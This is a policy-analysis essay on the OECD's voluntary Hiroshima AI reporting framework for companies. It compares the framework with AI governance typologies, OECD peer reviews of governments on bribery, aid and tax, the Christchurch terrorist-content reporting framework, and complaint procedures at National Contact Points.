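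A few proposals in their review do call for monitoring companies, but they would also give an international body real power over those companies. OpenAI's co-founders wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues, proposed a body that could make binding decisions on companies and halt the use of a generative AI model. An intergovernmental organisation that collects companies' own accounts of how they apply a voluntary code has no obvious place between these proposals and the soft-law forums.

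The framework may most closely match organisations that gather and disseminate data, such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization with its statistics on food production. Maas and Villalobos mention such organisations but leave them out of their seven models because they rarely feature in proposals for AI. Under the framework, the OECD mostly gathers and disseminates information. The framework's stated purpose, as quoted by the think tank Brookings, is to "facilitate transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures". However, good statistics need broad coverage and entries with consistent meanings, and voluntary reports with so much free text cannot guarantee either.

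### Checking the regulator or checking the company

Trager and colleagues most directly address who should be monitored. They distinguish international bodies that monitor jurisdictions from those that monitor firms, and they prefer the former.

Their main precedent is aviation. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes its level of compliance with international standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of those standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Airlines therefore have a strong interest in a competent regulator at home, although ICAO does not inspect them itself.

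The proposed International AI Organization would work in the same way. It would certify that a state had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. Participating states would refuse to import AI products whose supply chains included an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to it. To be certified, a state might have to write these restrictions into its own law. Trager and colleagues argue that this would make enforcement the default, since a state would have to use political capital to avoid enforcing the restrictions.

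Companies would still have to report in this system, but to their national regulator. Before building a large model, a firm would submit details of its training procedure, data and hardware. The regulator would have the technical means to check that the firm had used the hardware it reported, and could withdraw its licence. Under the OECD's scheme, companies report directly to the public, usually after the fact. Readers can criticise the reports but have no right to further information.

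The two designs also protect trade secrets differently. Trager and colleagues would keep sensitive information inside the company's home country, where a domestic regulator can see it but foreign inspectors cannot. The OECD's rules let each company decide what to disclose, so nobody outside the company needs to see sensitive information.

The proposed organisation would focus on states, with one exception. Small or less developed countries may be unable to afford a capable AI regulator, so it would monitor firms for them on request. It would do the technical work, and the home state would impose any legal penalties. The OECD also deals directly with companies, but it does so without a government's request and does no technical examination, and no state has promised to act on the results.

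Trager and colleagues explain the value of outside checks with a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company. If a sign named the owner of the house as the inspector, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". The reports on the OECD's website have the same weakness, because organisations write them about themselves. They can still be useful, because an organisation may check its practices before reporting on them, and a false report can be held against it later.

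Forestry is the closest match to the framework among the monitoring examples that Trager and colleagues give. The Forest Stewardship Council is a private organisation whose members include businesses and environmental groups. More than 40 certification bodies check firms against its standards, and a separate organisation oversees the certifiers. Certified wood can sell for a higher price because customers have more confidence in how it was produced. The HAIP Brand offers companies a similar public mark, but no certifiers check the companies that use it.

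The UN Advisory Body's list of functions, in the wording that GPD and ECNL give, separates "monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response" from "compliance and accountability based on norms". Monitoring risks means watching the technology and its effects. The OECD asks companies how they handle incidents, but an annual report is far too slow to serve as an emergency alert. Compliance and accountability is the better match, since the G7 wanted monitoring partly to foster accountability. The wording of that function does not specify whether states or companies should be held accountable. The framework gives the public some material for holding companies to account, but it produces no findings on compliance.

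### The governance triangle

*The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009), published more than a decade before the debate on AI institutions, offers a typology that includes companies. It sorts schemes that set standards for business by who runs them. The three corners of the triangle represent states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and a scheme lies closer to a group's corner the larger that group's role in it. Snidal later co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues.

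*International regulation without international government* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) describes seven zones in the triangle. One group dominates the schemes in each corner zone, two groups dominate those in each zone between a pair of corners, and all three have a significant role in the middle. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, in which governments, companies and NGOs promote openness about revenues from oil, gas and mining, belongs in the middle.

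All these schemes engage in regulatory standard-setting, which *Strengthening international regulation through transnational new governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) defines as issuing and implementing "nonbinding, voluntary standards of business conduct" where companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains by cutting corners, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none did. Technical standards usually solve a different problem. A manufacturer adopts the standard shape of an electrical plug out of self-interest, because customers have no use for a plug that doesn't fit.

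Most of the Code concerns problems of the first type. Independent testing takes a developer time and money, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Trager and colleagues also warn that competition can push firms into taking greater risks. Action 10, on technical standards, is more like the plug. Part of Action 7 is too, since a hidden label on an AI-generated image is of little use unless other companies' software can read it.

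Abbott and Snidal also anticipated the feature of the framework that is hardest to place in the AI typologies, which is that it is an intergovernmental initiative addressed to companies. Most rules made by intergovernmental organisations reach companies through national law, but Abbott and Snidal note that a few of these organisations have adopted norms that "aim to influence firms directly". They cite the UN Global Compact and the OECD's own Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Code is another such norm, though it comes from the G7, a less formal group.

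Regulatory standard-setting can involve five tasks, and the framework's position in the triangle depends on who carries them out:

- **Making rules:** The G7 governments wrote the Code, and the OECD wrote the questionnaire with outside help.
- **Promotion and implementation:** Governments, companies and international organisations promote the scheme, and companies implement the Code.
- **Monitoring:** Companies write the reports and the OECD publishes them.
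- **Judging compliance:** Nobody has this task.
- **Sanctions:** The OECD can remove a company from the Brand list.

Governments and their organisations therefore have the largest role, and companies come second. NGOs helped with the questionnaire and can criticise the published reports, but they have no formal role in the later tasks. This puts the framework between states and firms, closer to the state corner. It does not belong in the state corner itself, because companies do more than supply information. They also decide whether to report, and they helped design the questionnaire.

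The triangle fits the framework better than the AI typologies do, partly because it classifies schemes by who runs them and not by how strict they are. A programme with surprise inspections could occupy the same spot as one with no inspections. Some of the schemes that Abbott and Snidal discuss do very little checking. Their 2010 article notes that the Global Reporting Initiative does not monitor, certify or enforce the use of its standards for companies' sustainability reports. In a later collection, Abbott and Snidal combine the triangle with work on how international bodies govern through intermediaries, including work on orchestration.

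### The closest category in each typology

A scheme can fall into several categories without being an anomaly. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI governance to develop into a "regime complex", in which several institutions work within and across different functions. In a regime complex, the G7 could write norms, the OECD could collect reports, and auditors or national regulators could check those reports.

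Ho et al. and Maas and Villalobos classified the G7 and the OECD, but the table's placements of the reporting framework are inferences from each typology's definitions.

| Typology | Closest category | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: eight functions, four institutions | Norm-setting, with the mildest form of monitoring (Advanced AI Governance Organization) | The Code gives guidelines for developing AI; self-reporting counts as monitoring on their spectrum | Their formal definition of monitoring requires audits or certificates; standards work mainly through states |
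| Maas and Villalobos: seven models | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Governments agreed on informal standards as soft law; the examples include codes for companies | The model has no regular reporting; data-gathering bodies are outside the seven models |
| Trager and colleagues: monitoring of jurisdictions or firms | Monitoring of firms | An international body deals directly with companies | No inspection, no request from the home state and no link to market access |
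| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI: seven functions | Compliance and accountability based on norms | Public reports support accountability | The OECD makes no findings on compliance |
| Abbott and Snidal: states, firms and NGOs | Between states and firms, closer to states | Voluntary norms from governments address companies directly | The position does not show how strictly anyone checks the reports |

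## How OECD peer review of governments compares

The OECD monitors governments much more closely than it monitors companies in the Hiroshima scheme. Its main method is peer review, in which officials from other countries question a government about its policies and recommend changes. *Peer Review*, a 2002 study by Pagani for the OECD, defines the practice as the systematic assessment of one state's performance by other states, with the aim of helping the reviewed state improve its policies, adopt good practices and meet agreed standards. The OECD was already carrying out dozens of these reviews a year by then.

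### From questionnaire to published report

The OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), a chapter that draws on Pagani's study, describes three phases common to the organisation's reviews. In the preparation phase, OECD staff collect documents and send the government a questionnaire, and the government often assesses its own performance. In the consultation phase, the staff and officials from the examining countries discuss the evidence with the government. They sometimes visit the country and may talk to academics, interest groups and civil society. The staff then draft a report with conclusions and recommendations. In the assessment phase, the whole committee responsible for the subject debates the draft, with the reviewed country taking part, and usually adopts it by consensus. The next review starts from the recommendations of the last one.

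A company's report under the Hiroshima framework corresponds to the answers a government gives in the preparation phase of an OECD peer review. The OECD publishes the company's report at the point where a peer review would move on to questions.

The OECD distinguishes peer review from systems in which states send regular reports to an independent body that analyzes them. Peer reviewers investigate through dialogue and may use a questionnaire, mainly to guide the conversation. By this distinction, the Hiroshima framework is a reporting system, although its reports come from companies rather than states.

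Peer reviewers rely on peer pressure, since they cannot fine a government or order it to do anything. This pressure combines formal recommendations, private conversations, publicity and comparisons between countries. "Fears of peers?" (Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen, 2019), published in *Cooperation and Conflict*, compares five peer reviews and treats this pressure as a form of shaming. Some reviews also rank countries. The OECD warns that rankings help only if countries have accepted clear rules beforehand, and that the review can otherwise turn into a diplomatic quarrel over the rankings.

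Governments can also change their policies because they have learned something. In *Peer reviews*, Conzelmann describes two ways of bringing national policies into line with international standards. One is benchmarking and collective learning, and the other, more robust way is peer and public pressure.

The OECD's chapter gives four conditions for successful peer review. Participants need shared values, meaning they agree beforehand on the standards for judging performance. They need enough commitment to pay for the work and lend their officials as examiners. They need mutual trust, because a government will not hand sensitive documents to people it distrusts. The process also needs credibility, which it loses if the examiners lack expertise or favour their own country's interests. The OECD sees undue influence by the reviewed country as the greatest threat to credibility. The country should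 take part because that makes it more likely to act on the recommendations, but it should not be able to veto any part of the report.

These conditions reflect the OECD's own experience, and the chapter does not test them by comparing successful reviews with failed ones. They still help explain the advantages and drawbacks of the Hiroshima framework's lighter requirements. The framework needs little trust, because companies choose what to disclose, and little commitment beyond the time it takes to answer the questions. But each company writes its whole report, which gives it more influence over the result than the OECD fears a reviewed government might gain.

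### The Working Group on Bribery

The OECD's strictest peer review concerns bribery. The 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention legally binds all 46 parties to make it a crime to bribe foreign public officials in international business (OECD, 2026). The parties review one another in the Working Group on Bribery. The campaign group Transparency International has called this monitoring the "gold standard" (quoted in OECD, *Working Group on Bribery*).

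Monitoring is compulsory for every party, according to an OECD summary of the process (2024). When OECD governments suspended Russia from the Working Group in April 2022 over its war against Ukraine, they made an exception for monitoring, so Russia remains subject to review. By contrast, a company can leave the Hiroshima framework by not filing another report.

The current round, Phase 4, began in 2016. According to the OECD's guide to the procedure (2023), a review starts with a standard questionnaire. Staff add questions about the country's circumstances and do their own research. The reviewers look at specific allegations of bribery and at what investigators, prosecutors and courts did about them, and the government must supply any further information they request.

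Two other countries lead the examination. Each normally appoints two experts, who work with OECD staff. Where possible, one of the two countries has a legal system similar to that of the reviewed country. The examiners for the follow-up to the Phase 4 review of the United States came from Argentina and the United Kingdom. They were a legal adviser from Argentina's anti-corruption office, a lawyer from Britain's Serious Fraud Office, and an official from each country's foreign ministry (OECD, 2025). Every party examines two others over the full cycle, so each government knows the process as both examiner and reviewed country.

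The team spends two to four days in the country. It seeks the views of several government agencies, judges, members of parliament, companies and civil society groups. Government representatives may attend the meetings with people from outside government but should not intervene. Under the guide, examiners should compare the answers they hear, for instance to find out how well government agencies cooperate in practice. They can also use these answers to check the government's written ones.

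OECD staff then write a preliminary report that includes the examiners' views and draft recommendations. The government can comment and correct errors before the full Working Group discusses the draft in three readings. The Group adopts the report by "consensus minus one", which means that all members except the reviewed country must agree. The reviewed country can insist that the report record its objections. The OECD publishes the report on its website, and the government has two months to publish at least the summary and recommendations in a national language.

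Within two years, the government must report in writing on every recommendation and explain any failure to act. The Working Group then decides whether each recommendation has been fully, partially or not implemented. If a country continues to fall short, the Group can demand a progress report at every meeting, write to the responsible minister, send a delegation, repeat the evaluation, or publicly suspend the country's move to the next phase. It can take these measures in any order.

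It can also warn publicly that business partners may need to scrutinize companies from the country more closely. Those companies could lose contracts as a result, which would give them a reason to press their government for reform. The only formal penalty for a poor Hiroshima report, removal from the Brand list, is much milder.

Even the Working Group depends heavily on self-reporting. Bonucci, a former legal director of the OECD, and Maia Daniel point out in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (2026) that governments supply the enforcement statistics themselves. If a government quietly stops pursuing bribery cases, the change is hard to detect and shows up in the figures only after a delay. Bonucci and Maia Daniel therefore want lawyers, companies, academics and civil society groups to send in evidence throughout the cycle. They suggest passing it through established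 organisations, because people who report enforcement failures risk retaliation in some countries.

### Aid reviews and tax ratings

Reviews of development aid put more weight on learning. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a forum of donor governments, reviews each member's aid programme against the committee's agreed principles and the member's own goals. Reviewing members against their own goals resembles the Hiroshima rule that the OECD can remove a company whose actions are inconsistent with its own report.

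Under the procedure the OECD described in 2003, each donor underwent review every three to four years on average, and a review took about six months. Officials from two other members joined OECD staff for four or five days of meetings in the donor's capital. The team also visited one or two countries that received the donor's aid, spending about a week in each. The donor chose these countries in consultation with the staff and helped pay for the visits. The team looked for general features of the donor's work and did not evaluate individual projects. After the committee discussed the draft, the donor could propose factual changes at an editing session.

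This approach is friendlier than the bribery reviews and gives the donor more influence over what the examiners see. The OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023) still emphasises mutual trust and describes the aim as encouraging "continuous improvement". Staff collect lessons from individual reviews for the other members, much as they look for common practices in the Hiroshima reports. But in the peer reviews, examiners question the donor about its practices before anyone recommends them to others.

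Tax reviewers go further and give each jurisdiction a public rating. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which the OECD hosts, has more than 170 members, including many small financial centres. Its reviewers examine whether a jurisdiction can obtain information about bank accounts and company owners and pass it to a foreign tax authority on request. They then rate the jurisdiction compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Most reviewed jurisdictions are in the top two groups. The European Union uses the ratings when it draws up its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, so a low rating can have consequences beyond embarrassment.

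Good ratings alone do not show whether pressure has worked or the standard is easy to meet. Downs and colleagues illustrated this problem with imagined school orchestras.

Ratings also require a standard precise enough to apply to everyone in the same way. A reviewer can establish whether a tax authority has the legal power to obtain bank records, but would find it much harder to rate whether a company's measures against AI risks are "appropriate". Governments also dislike being compared, much as the companies that objected to scores for their Hiroshima reports did. At a June 2026 consultation on the next round of bribery reviews, Bonucci and Maia Daniel found participants wary of comparative country profiles. Readers tend to treat such profiles as league tables, which governments resist and can manipulate.

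### Does peer review change conduct?

Most people who take part in the bribery reviews believe the reviews put pressure on governments. An online survey in 2015 went to 192 government delegates and OECD staff, and 74 replied. About 76 percent said the Working Group exerts peer pressure to a large extent or completely, but only 51 percent said the same about public pressure. About 90 percent of the delegates who answered the question felt under pressure to carry out the recommendations they received. Yet 28 percent of respondents thought the reviews gave an accurate picture of a country's performance only to a limited extent. These are the opinions of insiders, and those who value the process may have been more likely to reply.

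Seventeen interviews with delegates and OECD staff between 2014 and 2020 suggest why pressure often fails to produce action. Delegates may feel uncomfortable when colleagues criticise their country in Paris, but they usually do not control the budget for investigations. Ministries that send nobody to the meetings feel less bound by the results. Several delegates said foreign bribery was a low political priority at home.

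The enforcement record is uneven. After two decades of reviews, 21 of the then 44 parties had never concluded a foreign bribery case. Transparency International counted seven active enforcers in 2018 and four in 2020. The United States, historically the most active, has since reduced its caseload and its involvement in the Working Group, according to Bonucci and Maia Daniel. Enforcement has continued elsewhere. In May 2026 the United Kingdom settled a foreign bribery case by deferred prosecution agreement, its first such settlement in five years.

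Reviews seem to have more effect when a scandal has already drawn attention to the problem. The United Kingdom passed its Bribery Act in 2010 after a major bribery scandal and a threat by the Working Group to blacklist British companies. It is hard to separate the two causes, but the reviewers had already identified the gaps in British law, so reformers had a list of changes ready when politicians became interested.

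Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, tested whether companies themselves behaved differently. Asking managers directly about bribes would not work well, because the Convention makes an honest answer riskier for those it covers. A fall in admitted bribery could just mean that managers had become less candid.

Jensen and Malesky therefore used the unmatched count technique, which hides whether any individual manager reported bribery. In its basic form, researchers randomly divide managers into two groups. The first group sees a list of harmless activities, and the second sees the same list with bribery added. Managers state only how many of the activities apply to their firm, not which ones. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, the difference of 0.2 implies that about 20 percent of firms paid bribes.

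Jensen and Malesky found that firms from Convention countries reduced their bribery relative to competitors from other countries after Phase 3 of the reviews began in 2010. Phase 3 focused on whether governments enforced their laws, which raised the risk for firms that paid bribes. This finding is better evidence than the survey of delegates because it concerns what companies did.

The study still leaves some doubt about the cause. Comparing the two groups of firms removes the effect of changes that affected both equally, such as a global recession, but it cannot so easily remove the effect of changes that mainly affected firms from Convention countries, such as the new British law. A relative fall could also arise partly because firms from outside the Convention paid more bribes, since they may see an opportunity when their rivals can no longer pay. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) test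 this possibility, which they call leakage, in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*.

The result is also weak evidence of whether publishing the Hiroshima reports changes companies' conduct. In the bribery reviews, governments press another government, which can then prosecute a company, but no prosecutor enforces the Code of Conduct. The leakage problem could still arise, because a developer that spends more on outside tests may lose business to one that neither tests nor reports.

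### The two approaches side by side

The table compares the main features of two peer reviews with those of the Hiroshima framework. The entries for aid reviews follow the 2003 description.

| Feature | Working Group on Bribery | Development aid reviews | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for parties to the Convention | All members of the committee | Voluntary |
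| Who reports | The government; OECD staff and outsiders add evidence | The government; examiners also interview others | The company |
| Who asks questions | Two examining states, OECD staff, then all members | Two examining states, OECD staff, then all members | Nobody routinely; the OECD may request supporting information |
| Visits | Two to four days in the country | Four to five days in the capital, plus visits to aid recipients | None |
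| Who writes the assessment | OECD staff with the examiners; the Working Group adopts it | OECD staff with the examiners | Nobody assesses individual companies |
| Can the reviewed party block it? | No, but it can record objections | It can propose factual corrections; the OECD advises against a veto | The company controls its entire report |
| What follows | A written report within two years, then possible further measures | Follow-up on recommendations and another review | Another report, or possible removal from the Brand list |
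| Normal interval | Five to seven years | Three to four years | One year |

Letting examiners question companies would probably make the largest difference. If a company reported that independent experts test its models before release, examiners could ask which models the experts tested, how long they had, who paid them and whether their findings had ever delayed a release. They could then ask the experts the same questions. People who only read the company's report have no way to get these answers.

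The Hiroshima framework is faster than peer review. A review cycle of five to seven years would be far too slow for AI, where the OECD replaced its first questionnaire after 15 months. An annual report can at least mention new products and risks while they are still current. Peer review is also expensive, and Bonucci and Maia Daniel report that several governments are tired of overlapping reviews by different international bodies.

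The two schemes also examine different parties. The Working Group assesses a state's laws and prosecutors, and uses companies' conduct mainly as evidence. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a review of how well governments persuade or compel their developers to follow the Code. This would resemble the system Trager and colleagues propose, in which an international body certifies national regulators. But the Code does not require governments to regulate, so the examiners would first need an agreed standard for judging them.

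### Could companies review each other?

The OECD presents publication as a way for companies to learn from their peers. A developer can read how others organise their safety tests and copy what seems useful. But much of the learning in a peer review of governments comes from conversation, when officials explain how they handled difficult cases and colleagues challenge them. AI companies could try something similar, with two developers examining a third and OECD staff drafting the report.

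If AI companies reviewed one another, competition law would limit what they could discuss. The European Union and the United States both prohibit some agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and sharing commercially sensitive information can break these rules. A reviewer who asks how a company tests its next model may also learn what the model can do, what it costs to run and when it will go on sale. An agreement to hold back a model until the reviewers were satisfied would be riskier than a discussion of test methods, because it would directly restrict what a company could sell.

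Companies could reduce the risk by choosing reviewers who have no part in pricing or product planning, or by passing sensitive information through an independent third party. Publishing everything also helps, because no competitor then gets private access to another's plans. But a company will leave out of a public report anything it doesn't want its rivals to know.

Trade secrets present a similar difficulty. The Working Group's rules let governments provide confidential information, sometimes only orally during a visit, and the examiners keep it out of the published report. Confidentiality is easier to protect between governments than between AI developers. A British prosecutor gains little commercially from learning how Argentina investigates a case, but an engineer who has seen a rival's training methods will still know them after the review.

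A company reviewing a competitor might exaggerate its faults to win customers, or overlook them in the hope of similar treatment later. Such leniency has a precedent in accounting, where large American firms used to review each other's audit work. In January 2002, a month after its client Enron went bankrupt, Arthur Andersen announced a favourable review by Deloitte. Congress created a public board that year to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

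Nuclear power offers a more encouraging example. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after the Chernobyl disaster, sends experienced staff from other operators to examine plants. Operators have good reason to help each other because they often sell electricity in separate markets and a serious accident at one plant can damage the whole industry. The association keeps its plant reviews confidential, which encourages candour but gives the public less information than the OECD's website does.

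AI developers share some of this interest in avoiding accidents, but the largest ones compete for the same customers and researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI still carried out a limited form of mutual review in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on some of the other's publicly available models and published the results. These tests did not require either company to open its internal procedures to the other. Much of the Hiroshima questionnaire covers those procedures, including who can approve a release and how a company protects its model weights.

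A more modest option would be a public meeting where developers, outside experts and OECD staff discussed reports that companies had already published. Nobody would need access to trade secrets, and the risk under competition law would be much smaller. A company that had written vaguely about its outside tests would face questions from people who understand the subject. It could decline to answer, but everyone at the meeting would see it decline.

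## Earlier schemes in which companies report or answer to international bodies

The OECD had asked companies to report on themselves before it took on the Hiroshima framework, and had spent decades encouraging them to follow recommendations that no court enforces. Some of these schemes, and a similar one at the United Nations, have run long enough to show how companies respond.

### Reports on terrorist content

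In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack. That August, Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, announced at the G7 summit in Biarritz that Australia, New Zealand and the OECD would fund a project on voluntary reporting by online platforms (Morrison, *More action to prevent online terror*, 2019). At the time, few platforms reported on terrorist and violent extremist content, and those that did used different measures. According to Scoop's *OECD Joins Christchurch Call To Action*, a standard template would make it possible to add up and compare their reports.

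The OECD launched the Voluntary Transparency Reporting Framework on 3 May 2022. Platforms fill in a questionnaire on 12 topics, and the public can read the answers on a website. The OECD (2022) had spent two years consulting more than 100 experts, and all 38 member countries supported the result. The OECD planned to add harder questions for companies that wanted to report more, and then to cover child sexual abuse material and possibly disinformation, bullying and fraud. The Hiroshima framework has much the same design. The launch announcement for the 2022 framework describes no procedure for checking the answers.

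It is hard to tell how many platforms took part. The launch announcement gives no number, and a few months later Llanos (2022), in *Transparency Reporting on Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online 2022*, a study for the OECD, still called the website a "pilot portal". The OECD's current page, *Online safety and well-being*, says the framework showed that countries can agree on international standards for transparency reporting, but does not mention how many platforms filed reports or whether the website still accepts them. The OECD would probably have advertised a long list of participants, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that few platforms took part.

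The OECD separately counts how many of the world's 50 most popular content-sharing services publish any report on terrorist content, in any format and on any website. These figures are easy to mistake for participation in the framework. Llanos found five such services in the first edition, published in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 15 in 2022. The number had more than doubled before the OECD's website opened. In the next edition, *Transparency Reporting on Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online, 4th Edition*, Beauvais found that it had risen only to 17, that one service had stopped reporting, and that three of the four newest reporters gave very little information.

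The new template did not make platforms' reports easy to compare either. Beall, Cocker and colleagues wrote in *Pathways to Meaningful Transparency* (2023), 16 months after the launch, that there was still no widely accepted standard. Their working group was part of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded. Some of the group's members wanted more data on how much material platforms remove, while others wanted to know how platforms decide what to remove. Beauvais still found comparisons across platforms "difficult, if not impossible".

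Llanos writes that platforms historically disclosed so little because collecting the data takes time and because critics can use any admission of error against the company in court or in the press. Motive seems to matter more than staffing, since JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and images, publishes reports even though one person runs it. Llanos also found that only eight of the 50 services extremists use most published reports. By the next edition, the number had fallen to six. Extremist groups or their sympathisers run many of these services, and they will not explain in a questionnaire how they remove extremist content.

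Governments have since turned to legislation, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to publish reports on how they moderate content. The first reports on a common template were due at the end of February 2026. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026) lists some of the required figures, including orders from national authorities, median response times and notices from users, broken down by type of content, country and month. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision that affects a user to a public database. Researchers can partly check the totals in a platform's report against these records, a check that readers of the Hiroshima reports do not have.

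The OECD now writes that governments had long trusted that voluntary measures would be enough, and that the persistence of the worst content has shown the limits of this approach. It is describing two decades of self-regulation, not its own questionnaire in particular. Still, the first reports using the EU's compulsory template came less than four years after the OECD launched that questionnaire.

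### Complaints to National Contact Points

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments adopted in 1976, recommend how companies should treat workers, customers, the environment and the communities where they operate. Each of the 52 governments that adhere to the Guidelines must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and, since 2000, has handled complaints about companies operating in or from its country. Any interested person or organisation may complain. Companies do not sign up to the Guidelines, so they cannot avoid scrutiny by declining to join.

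The office first decides whether a complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. It then publishes a final statement, often with recommendations, and is expected to follow up. Some offices also determine whether the company observed the Guidelines. The offices cannot fine a company or force it to take part.

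In April 2021, for example, an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office about Uber's treatment of drivers around the world. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation, so the office examined the complaint itself. In May 2025 it found that Uber had not done enough to address the risk that drivers earned less than a living wage, had not involved drivers properly in decisions, and had blocked drivers' accounts without adequate transparency or means of appeal. Part of the concern was that algorithms played a role in those decisions. The office recommended changes and promised to check on them after a year. The drivers obtained a public finding against a named company, which the OECD does not offer under the Hiroshima framework, but it took four years.

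National Contact Points have handled more than 900 cases over 25 years, according to the OECD's *Large companies need to turn commitments to responsible business conduct into action* (2026). The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) counts 120 new cases in 2025, more than twice the previous record. Individuals brought 71 percent of them, up from 23 percent the year before. Five Contact Points received about half of the new cases.

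The offices closed 56 cases in 2025. They rejected 26 after an initial assessment and took up the other 30. They accepted 86 percent of the cases brought by non-governmental organisations but only 39 percent of those brought by individuals, perhaps because individuals find it harder to build a case or misunderstand what the offices can do. Seven of the 30 accepted cases ended in agreement. In another seven, the office determined that the company had not observed the Guidelines. The most common obstacle to an agreement was that the company refused mediation, although this happened less often than in earlier years.

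Cases took 29 months on average, about twice the recommended time. Sixteen of the cases concluded in 2024 had included plans for follow-up, but the offices reported following up on recommendations in only six cases in 2025. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of these six cases and none in another two, and the office reached no conclusion in the remaining two.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that supports complainants, is more critical of the results. SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* reports that the network examined 250 complaints from the first 15 years and concluded that they almost never led to companies being held accountable. SOMO, a Dutch research centre in the network, files complaints of its own, so it has a stake in the reforms it wants. On more recent cases, OECD Watch acknowledges in *State of Remedy 2024*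 that a few offices get meaningful results, and blames much of the trouble elsewhere on understaffing, with fewer than two permanent employees in a typical office. In *State of Remedy 2025* (2026), it credits many complaints with changing business practices, but argues that only binding rules will make companies act responsibly.

### Could complaints replace inspection?

A complaint procedure takes little work to run until someone files a complaint, whereas inspectors have to check every company. This makes it an attractive alternative for an organisation that does not want to inspect AI companies, but it depends on someone outside the company noticing the problem.

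Complaints are better suited to visible harm than to missing safeguards. Uber's drivers knew what they earned and when the app had locked them out. People harmed by an AI system may also know enough to complain, for instance if a chatbot gave them dangerous advice or an automated system rejected their job application. But much of the Code of Conduct concerns precautions inside the company. If a developer skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside has a reason to complain. The employees who know about it may have signed confidentiality agreements, and would risk their careers by speaking up.

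The National Contact Points can already handle cases involving AI companies. The OECD counts social media and AI firms as part of the information and communication sector, whose share of cases in 2025 was almost double its average since 2011. In 2026 the OECD adopted its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI. Due diligence here means a continuing process in which a company looks for harm it may cause or contribute to, tries to prevent it, tracks and reports the results, and helps repair any damage. The Guidelines already set this expectation for companies in general, and the AI guidance explains what it involves for those that supply, build or use AI systems.

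The guidance gives complainants and National Contact Points a more detailed standard to cite, but it creates no new legal duty or place to complain. The OECD says only that the Contact Points' role in AI cases "may continue to evolve". A complainant could combine the two OECD schemes by submitting a company's Hiroshima report as evidence of the safeguards it claims to have, and asking a National Contact Point to examine whether the company carried them out. The Contact Point would judge the company against the Guidelines, not the G7's Code, but the two overlap on matters such as identifying and disclosing risks.

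Companies often announce policies without reporting much action. The OECD studied the public disclosures of the world's 10,000 largest listed companies and found that 69 percent had policies and management systems for responsible conduct. Half said they used social or environmental criteria to choose suppliers, but fewer than 20 percent reported assessing the risks those suppliers posed, and only 3 percent disclosed improvements in health and safety at their suppliers' workplaces. These figures do not measure conduct directly, since some companies may do more than they disclose, but they suggest that companies will look better on a questionnaire about policies than on one about results.

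### Tax reports and the review of governments

Multinational companies can reduce their tax by recording profits in low-tax countries, even if they do little business there. A tax authority that sees only a local subsidiary's accounts may not notice. Under an OECD and G20 standard, groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million therefore have to file a country-by-country report setting out their income, profit, taxes paid and economic activity in each place where they operate. If a group reported making a third of its profit in a country where it has ten employees, for example, the tax authority could ask why.

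The group normally files with the tax authority of its home country, which passes the report to authorities in the other countries concerned. The authorities use it to assess the risk that the group is shifting profits (RegFollower, 2025). The report helps officials decide what to investigate, but it does not prove that a company owes more tax. Officials can then demand documents, audit the company and bill it for any tax owed.

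Governments review one another's operation of this system, checking whether each jurisdiction has a law requiring the reports, can exchange them with others, keeps them confidential, and uses them only for permitted purposes. The September 2025 review covered 142 jurisdictions. Dancau (2025), in *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025*, reports that more than 120 had a legal framework, 101 had agreements for exchanging reports, and 89 had sufficient rules on how officials may use them. According to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025), these laws cover almost all groups above the revenue threshold.

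In this design, national authorities monitor companies, and other governments monitor the national authorities. The reviewers do not need to read companies' reports, so a country can do well in the review even if one of its companies files false figures. The tax authority is responsible for detecting those figures. Trager and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI.

There is some evidence that the reports affect companies even though the public cannot read them. Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, compared European groups just above and below the €750 million threshold, which should be alike in most other respects. Those that had to report paid a modestly higher effective tax rate, by one to two percentage points. Joshi found less evidence that they had moved profits back to where they did business.

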